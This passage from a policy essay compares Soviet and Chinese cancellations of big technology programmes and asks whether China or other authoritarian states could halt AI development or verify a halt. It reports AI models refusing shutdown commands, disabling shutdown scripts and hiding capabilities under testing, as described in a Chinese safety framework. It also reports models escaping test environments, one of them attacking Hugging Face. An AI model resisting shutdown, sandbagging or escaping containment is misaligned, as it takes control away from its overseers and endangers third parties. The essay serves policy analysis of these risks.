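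China announced successful interception tests in 2010, 2013 and 2014, although the United States believes that the 2014 test was of an anti-satellite weapon. Li (2013) argued in *What China's Missile Intercept Test Means* that the 2013 test did not show that China had decided to build a national system. Two army officials told MacDonald and Ferguson that the question was still under discussion. By 2015, then, China had the technology Mao wanted but had not committed to building the shield.

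Reviving crewed flight took more than a note from Deng. Opponents said that the money would do more good elsewhere in a poor country, and that repeating what the Americans and Soviets had done decades earlier would impress nobody. The experts also disagreed about the vehicle. In July 1988, four months before Buran flew, a committee gave a space shuttle 84 points and a capsule 83.69. By May 1990 it had settled on the capsule, which Xinmin Weekly describes as simpler, cheaper and more reliable.

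Early in 1991 Premier Li Peng reportedly said that China had to pursue crewed flight, though he could not call the decision wise. Admiral Liu Huaqing, probably acting for the retired Deng, wrote to the leaders that the cost would be manageable over several decades. The Politburo's Standing Committee, its innermost group, approved the programme on 21 September 1992. China flew an astronaut in October 2003 and has since built a space station. Officials now plan to send a crew to the Moon as early as 2030, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Chinese HSF Launches Automated and Crewed*, a fact sheet updated in August 2026.

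Kulacki and Lewis conclude that China follows the leading technical powers, and that fear of falling behind moved its leaders more than the hope of popularity at home. Their evidence is good, since both Sputnik and Reagan's speech set off Chinese programmes. If they are right, Deng's cancellations would last only as long as he believed China could safely wait. He cancelled crewed flight in 1978, and eight years later he signed the note that led to its return.

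China resumed building airliners for a different reason. Its attempts to work with foreign manufacturers had failed, largely over sharing technology, so it founded the state company COMAC in 2008. COMAC's C919 is a new twin-engined aircraft that competes with the Boeing 737. It owes little to the Y-10's layout, but like the Y-10 it uses foreign engines.

### Chinese and Soviet decision-making compared

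China and the Soviet Union both used small committees to push weapons programmes past rival ministries, but the Chinese committees were closer to the top leaders. Until 1982 the defence science commission reported directly to the Politburo and the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces. The Soviet VPK was part of the government. China's Party also relies on leading groups, which bring the heads of several ministries together under a senior leader whose position gives the group's decisions weight.

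The Special Committee worked in much the same way. Li Peng chaired its meetings on crewed flight in January and August 1992. The committee then sent a formal request to the Party leadership, which agreed within a month. The leadership created a single office under the committee to run the project. An NDU Press (2015) study of China's neutron bomb lists Deng among the committee members who met a leading weapons scientist in 1978 and 1979 to discuss priorities. In those years Deng was cutting Shuguang and moving resources away from missile defence.

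A committee like this could probably stop a programme across several ministries faster than the Soviet system, which took 20 months to issue a joint decree on the N1. But China, like the Soviet Union, was slow to formalise decisions after quickly stopping work. Shuguang lingered for years after Mao's order, and Project 640 was formally closed only after two years.

Opponents of crewed flight got their best chance in 1997, when the capsule was 18 months behind schedule. The project's managers had promised the Central Committee a launch by 1999. General Shen Rongjun, the deputy head of the project, warned the engine builders that missing that date would put the whole programme in serious trouble. They agreed to cut their tests short, and the project converted a capsule meant for ground testing into a flight model. Korolev had taken a similar risk when he decided not to test-fire the N1's first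 stage, but the first Shenzhou flew almost perfectly in November 1999, and the opposition faded.

Mao and Deng had more personal authority than Brezhnev, who could not choose between two rival missiles. A remark from Mao was enough to send the astronauts home, and Deng could redirect the state although he was formally head of neither the state nor the Party. Chinese scientists had correspondingly less power than Soviet ones. Glushko refused to build the N1's engines and kept his job, while Qian, the most famous engineer in China, would not ask Zhou for money. But Chinese politics changed greatly after Mao. By the late 1980s committees were spending years arguing over crewed flight, and Kulacki and Lewis are reluctant to generalise from one leader's era to the next.

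China was also much poorer. Soviet officials had counted on the state to find the money for the N1, and it did. Yang Guoning asked one office after another to fund Shuguang and got nothing. Kornai's soft budget constraint describes the N1 well, but Shuguang faced a firm limit on funding, which made it easier to stop. This is one reason to expect a richer China to find stopping harder.

Local governments complicate cancellation in China in a way they did not in the Soviet rocket industry, whose factories belonged to ministries in Moscow. Chinese cities and provinces own companies, invest in them and compete for national projects. Shanghai built the Y-10, then the American airliners, and its government is now a shareholder in COMAC. Beijing could cancel one aircraft, but Shanghai still had a workforce and a reason to bid for the next.

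Companies could also affect what happened to a project, whereas Soviet design bureaus had no customer except the state. Boeing's decision ended the MD-90 in Shanghai, and an airline that had been allocated two of the aircraft by the Chinese government was soon trying to sell them. A company with paying customers might also keep a product going after the state withdrew its money. The Y-10 had no such customers, and the state airline that might have bought it was already flying Boeings.

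## What it would take to stop an AI project in China or another authoritarian state

The Chinese state owned Shuguang, Project 640 and the Y-10, so nobody else could continue them once its leaders withdrew support. In AI, the government pays for laboratories, computing centres and military systems, but private companies train the country's best-known models and sell access to them. An order to stop Chinese AI would therefore have to specify whose work it covered.

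### Who builds Chinese AI and who directs it

DeepSeek, the company best known abroad, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models and has invested in Moonshot, the start-up behind Kimi. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. All of them have published the weights of important models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file.

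The Chinese state does its own research at places such as Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In January 2025 it set up a 60-billion-yuan fund to invest in AI. State-owned telecoms companies and local governments built many of the country's AI computing centres. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) put national AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 calculations a second) at the end of June 2026, but did not separate state from private machines.

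China also no longer has the shortage of money it had when Shuguang ended. It spent more than 3.92 trillion yuan on research of all kinds in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030* (2026).

Chinese AI companies often have both state and private owners. For example, funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu have bought into Z.AI. The army also uses private companies' work, and in 2025 Reuters found military procurement notices that named DeepSeek's models. The large state-owned enterprises are potential customers, and Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026) discusses how they will use AI over the next five years.

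The Party sets the general direction through its Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023 and headed by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang. The five-year plan for 2026–30 calls for more "AI Plus", the policy of using AI in every industry. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets under that policy for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In November 2026 state planners promised to take the policy further, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

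In *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* (2026), an essay in a Party journal, Yang Jianlei writes that the "new whole-nation system", the Party's name for state-led mobilisation of money and talent, gives long and risky basic research in AI a firm institutional guarantee. This guarantee is close to what Kornai called a soft budget constraint, except that Yang counts it as a strength.

The plan leaves much to companies. In *Letting the Thousand-Mile Horse of AI Run Fast and Steady* (People's Daily, 2026), Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong write that the market should decide which technical routes AI takes. So Chinese AI has no equivalent of the August 1964 decree that ordered a Soviet Moon landing, and nobody can end it by revoking a single document.

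### The means of stopping it

Registration is the most routine control. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services. But the rules exempt research and development that has not reached the public, so a company could train a dangerous model for years without registering anything. In December 2026, Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, called for market-entry controls on high-risk AI, better algorithm filing and regular emergency drills (*Speeding Up the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System*). His article appeared in People's Daily, but it is only a scholar's proposal.

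Chips are a stronger control because training one of the most capable models takes many thousands of them. Yang Jianlei concedes that China still depends on foreign suppliers for the best training chips, and the Chinese government decides which of those may enter the country. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. That September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying another Nvidia product. Officials wanted the companies to buy Chinese chips and were not trying to slow AI, but an order to buy no chips at all would use the same authority.

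Some projects depend on state money far more than others. A local government in Wuhan backed a chip factory called HSMC, with planned investment of 128 billion yuan. The money ran out in 2020, and early the next year the managers told the staff to leave, before the factory had made any chips for sale. A state laboratory could end in the same way, but losing state money would not stop Alibaba, which announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan of its own on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is more than six times the size of the national AI fund.

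The government has also restricted travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports. These limits keep knowledge in the country but don't stop any work. They would matter in a halt because a Chinese AI researcher who lost a job in Beijing could otherwise find one in Singapore or California, whereas Korolev's engineers could not have taken the N1 to a foreign employer.

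There are two famous precedents in China for sudden orders to private firms. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, criticised financial regulators in a speech. They summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have raised at least 34 billion dollars. Trading was due to begin two days later. In July 2021 the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council jointly ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits, and banned them from raising money on the stock market. Soviet joint decrees also came from the party's Central Committee and the government. The founder of New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, said in January 2022 that it had dismissed 60,000 people and that its revenue had fallen by 80 per cent.

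Bitcoin mining is physically much closer to AI, since it also uses warehouses full of chips and a lot of electricity. In May 2021 the Chinese government said it would crack down on mining, and the provinces shut the mines within weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 44 per cent in May to zero in July. By September its estimate was back above a fifth, probably because miners who had hidden their location were showing up in the data again, so a large part of the industry seems to have continued in secret.

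Unlike these halts, one in 2011 was about the safety of a technology the leaders wanted. On 16 March, five days after the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, China's State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear power stations and ordered inspections of the existing ones, which kept running. It resumed approvals nineteen months later, in October 2012, but kept inland sites on hold. The leaders stopped approvals even though the accident had happened in another country and nuclear power was valuable to China.

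| Means | What it would stop in AI | What it would leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Public launches | Training and internal use |
| Chip controls | Growth in computing power | Clusters already built |
| State finance | State laboratories and some start-ups | Companies with their own income |
| Travel limits | Emigration of staff | All work inside China |
| Direct order | Any activity the order names | Hidden work and published weights |

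### What Chinese officials and scientists say about halting

Official Chinese warnings about losing control of AI go back to 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces them through successive versions of a safety framework written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. In September 2024 its drafters wrote that they could not rule out that AI might one day obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later they added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly, and made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles.

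The current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is more concrete. It describes models that refused a user's command to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script, and others that noticed they were being tested and hid what they could do. The committee concludes that such behaviour raises new doubts about whether people can interrupt an AI system. It also says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether this outruns their ability to predict and control it.

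This is unusually direct language for a government standards body. Yet the same committee calls innovation and development the "first priority", and none of its five principles names an ability or an incident that would oblige a developer to stop training, though it does promise timely measures against risks to human survival. The framework is guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said on state television that regulators can still use it to measure companies (CCTV News's *News 1+1* (2026)). CCTV News's *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) says the checking would combine companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

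Binding rules are coming first for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Guidelines issued in May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and the government has commissioned a mandatory national standard. These rules cover stopping a running system but not stopping a research programme.

Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must "always remain under human control", and compared it to a fine horse that has to run both fast and steadily. Party commentators repeated the image for weeks. *Letting the Thousand-Mile Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steady* (2026), on the Qiushi website, called stability without speed stagnation and speed without stability a gamble. Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Slips Out of Control?* (2026), published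 on the same site a week later, accepted loss of control as a real risk but said the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop AI.

Chinese officials have been colder towards foreign proposals to slow down. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the American company Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, and called AI a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as fearmongering and saw the proposals as an attempt to hold China back.

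In the same weeks Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the risks of AI. He listed six, including a threat to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). That risk may matter most for a halt, because a Party leader will take seriously a machine that could weaken the Party's hold on the country, whether or not he believes AI could cause human extinction. American companies have no comparable reason to stop.

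In November the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese reactions, quotes Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, who considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article does not call for a slowdown, though, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Meanwhile, some companies want their next products to use the process that worries the standards committee. Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

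Some scientists are blunter than the Party. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, said in July 2026 that humanity must never forget its responsibility to control AI, and that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed (Guancha's *The Risk That AI Replaces Humans and Causes Their Extinction Has Always Existed* (2026)). In Beijing in 2024, Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and several other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in signing a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

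People like Zeng can speak publicly, which is an advantage over the Soviet case. Mozzhorin had to give his 1966 warning about the Moon landing in a closed meeting. General warnings about AI now appear in the Party's own press. It is less certain that an engineer with evidence against one company's model or one army project would get it past their managers.

### Where the Soviet cases fit

No published study seems to apply the N1 or Buran to AI, so the comparison is an inference, and a fairly long one.

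The best argument that an authoritarian state could stop an AI project is that few people would have to agree. Ustinov decided to cancel the N1 in a meeting with eight officials, and later protests failed to reverse the decision. China's tutoring companies had similarly little recourse against the government's order in 2021, since no opposition party took up their cause and no court was going to suspend it.

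Some Chinese writers are proud of the state's power to restrain companies. Yu Yongjie argued in Beijing Youth Daily that Westerners fear AI because nobody can restrain the companies that own it, whereas in China any force that damages society's basic welfare "will certainly be corrected" (Yu (2026), in *What We Should Fear Most Are the People Holding the "Lethal Weapon"*). The record of 2020 and 2021 supports his view that the state can act, but his argument is weaker on whether it would notice a problem. Officials who knew about the N1's problems for years found it safer to keep quiet, and officials whose government praises a technology daily have similar reasons to do so.

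Sunk costs should be easier to write off for private AI projects than they were for the N1. If Beijing stopped Alibaba from training larger models, shareholders would bear most of the loss and no official would have to sign for it. But city funds own part of Z.AI, and their managers would probably behave more like the Soviet officials who were unwilling to sign for the N1's losses.

China also has a replacement programme ready, as the Soviet Union had space stations for many of the N1's engineers. It could move researchers and chips from training ever larger models to installing existing ones in factories and hospitals, which is already the aim of "AI Plus". If China ever halts frontier training, it will most likely do so this way. The shift would meet less resistance than closing laboratories and could pass for ordinary industrial policy. It would also leave every chip and researcher in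 place, so the government could return to frontier training within weeks.

### Where they do not fit

By 1974 the N1 had lost the race to the Moon and had never had a customer, so Ustinov gave up something nobody around him needed. A Chinese leader who stopped AI would be giving up a technology that has many customers, including the army, and that nearly every ministry has promised to use. Chinese commentators also think the AI race is still open. Chen and Li place China in the first rank worldwide and describe a winner-takes-all contest in which being "one step slow" may leave a country on the back foot.

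Beijing's sudden crackdowns on Chinese companies are misleading precedents for a similar reason. It acted against Ant and the tutoring companies because it thought they were harming the country, and no foreign rival gained much when they shrank. Beijing could also destroy its AI industry, but its leaders would have to want to, and for now they have made developing AI a goal of the five-year plan.

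AI development is also more widely spread than the N1 programme was. Hundreds of organisations supplied the N1, but one bureau designed it and one factory built it, so Glushko could stop the core of the programme with an enterprise order. Dozens of Chinese companies and institutes train models. City governments back them and would want to keep them, as Shanghai did with aircraft. But only a handful of organisations own enough advanced chips to train a frontier model, and the government knows who they are. Dispersion would make it very hard to stop people using AI, but only moderately hard to stop the largest training runs.

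Model weights are the most serious problem. Scrapping the N1 rockets made it expensive for the Soviet Union to reverse the cancellation, but a model's weights fit on a few disks and do not age. A halt also comes too late for models already published. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. If Beijing had closed Moonshot the next day, any copies of the weights already downloaded would have kept working.

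TC260's list of weaknesses in open models includes that users can remove their safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. Meng Fanzhe defends open models in People's Daily, arguing that the more people see the code, the fewer risks go unnoticed (Meng (2026), in *Mastering the Thousand-Mile Horse of AI*). Meng cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face's engineers analysed the attack with Z.AI's open GLM-5.2 after restricted American models proved less useful. Meng is right that open models help defenders, but the committee's point is what matters for a halt, because nobody can recall open models once they are released.

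### What a rival's lead does

The Soviet Union kept working on the N1 even though it was far behind, and ended the project only after the Americans had stopped going to the Moon. It then copied their shuttle. Reagan's missile-defence speech set off a Chinese research programme in much the same way. In these cases, governments spent more when a rival was ahead and were able to stop once the rival lost interest.

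The reasoning behind this can be put as a rough inequality. Suppose a government believes that stopping its own AI project would reduce the chance of a disaster by an amount Δ*p*, that the disaster would cost *D*, that the rival will carry on with probability *q*, and that falling behind an active rival would cost *L*. Stopping pays if

Δ*p* × *D* > *q* × *L*.

If a rival carries on, a state loses a lot by stopping and does little to reduce the risk, because the rival's systems could cause the same disaster anyway. If the rival stops first, the state loses less by stopping and reduces the risk more. Nicolas Miailhe, a French specialist in AI governance, told a Chinese newspaper in October 2026 that if one power chooses not to be bound, the others have little reason to slow down alone (The Paper's *If AI Had a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (2026)).

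For the N1, *D* was the cost of another failed rocket, which the country could survive, and by 1974 *L* was close to zero because the Americans had stopped going to the Moon. For AI, someone who expects a catastrophe puts *D* so high that even a small Δ*p* justifies stopping, while someone who thinks of AI as a productivity tool counts only *L*. Most Chinese officials appear to be nearer the second view. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AI as capable as people but not yet in AI far more capable than people. A company or ministry that thinks this way will put *D* too low for the inequality to hold.

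An accident might change the estimate, as Fukushima did for nuclear power. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a modest test of this. Chinese state media covered it at length and took it as proof that loss of control was possible, then used it to recommend Chinese models and criticise American regulation. An accident with a Chinese model inside China would be harder to use that way. Nobody can predict whether the leaders would respond by freezing new training, as they froze approvals for new nuclear plants in 2011, or by holding a secret inquiry and speeding up the programme.

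A mutual slowdown would avoid the problem of stopping alone, and there are small signs of interest in one. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's short published account of the meeting adds little detail. Guardrails would be much weaker than a halt, and any stronger agreement would depend on each side's ability to check on the other.

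### Could outsiders verify a halt?

The N1 is a discouraging precedent for verifying a halt from outside. Analysts could see its launch pads in satellite images, but for some time they could not tell whether the rocket had been cancelled or was under repair. Data centres are also easy to see from above because they are big and give off heat, but they look the same whether their chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. If a state redirected its AI programme instead of ending it, which is the likeliest outcome, the change would be almost invisible from above.

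Anyone cheating on a ban would need to hide only a small share of China's computing power. In 2023 the American government set a reporting threshold of 10^26 calculations for training runs. China's reported capacity is 2,185 exaflops, or 2.185 × 10^21 calculations a second. One per cent of that, running without interruption, would reach the threshold in about 53 days, or in about five months if the chips ran at a more realistic third of their nominal speed. The largest models of 2026 probably need more, and China's capacity is spread over many sites and includes older chips that are poor at training. Even so, an inspector who accounted for 95 per cent of China's computing power could not rule out a forbidden run.

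Researchers have proposed ways around this. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could later check whether a training run took place as declared. The scheme needs the chips' owners to cooperate and someone to track where the chips are, so it might work under a treaty but would not help an outsider monitor an uncooperative state.

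Outsiders have one source that the CIA lacked in 1974. Chinese companies publish their models and papers, and people would notice if they all stopped at once for a long time. But like the empty launch pads, this silence would not prove that the work had ended, because a government could also cause it by moving its best work into secret laboratories.

### Russia and the Gulf monarchies

Stopping AI projects is less urgent in Russia. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russian companies are well behind the American and Chinese ones, and sanctions make it hard to buy chips. The main developers are Sberbank, which is majority state-owned, and Yandex, so the Kremlin could probably stop either one's work with a phone call. It has little reason to do so, and the AI it values most guides drones in Ukraine. Russian companies can also build on Chinese models.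 T-Bank, a private Russian bank, built language models on Alibaba's published Qwen weights, which no Chinese order could now withdraw.

In the Gulf the patrons are members of the ruling families. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs the AI company G42. In Saudi Arabia Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, which the state's investment fund launched in May 2025. Each man could end his project, but he would have to admit a mistake. These countries import their best chips under American export licences, which gives Washington a veto that no foreign government had over the N1. Under American pressure, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in 2024. Without outside pressure, the rulers seem to prefer shrinking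 a project to cancelling it. Planners of The Line, a 170-kilometre city in the Saudi desert, expected 1.5 million residents by 2030. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that they had cut the figure to fewer than 300,000, with 2.4 kilometres built by then.
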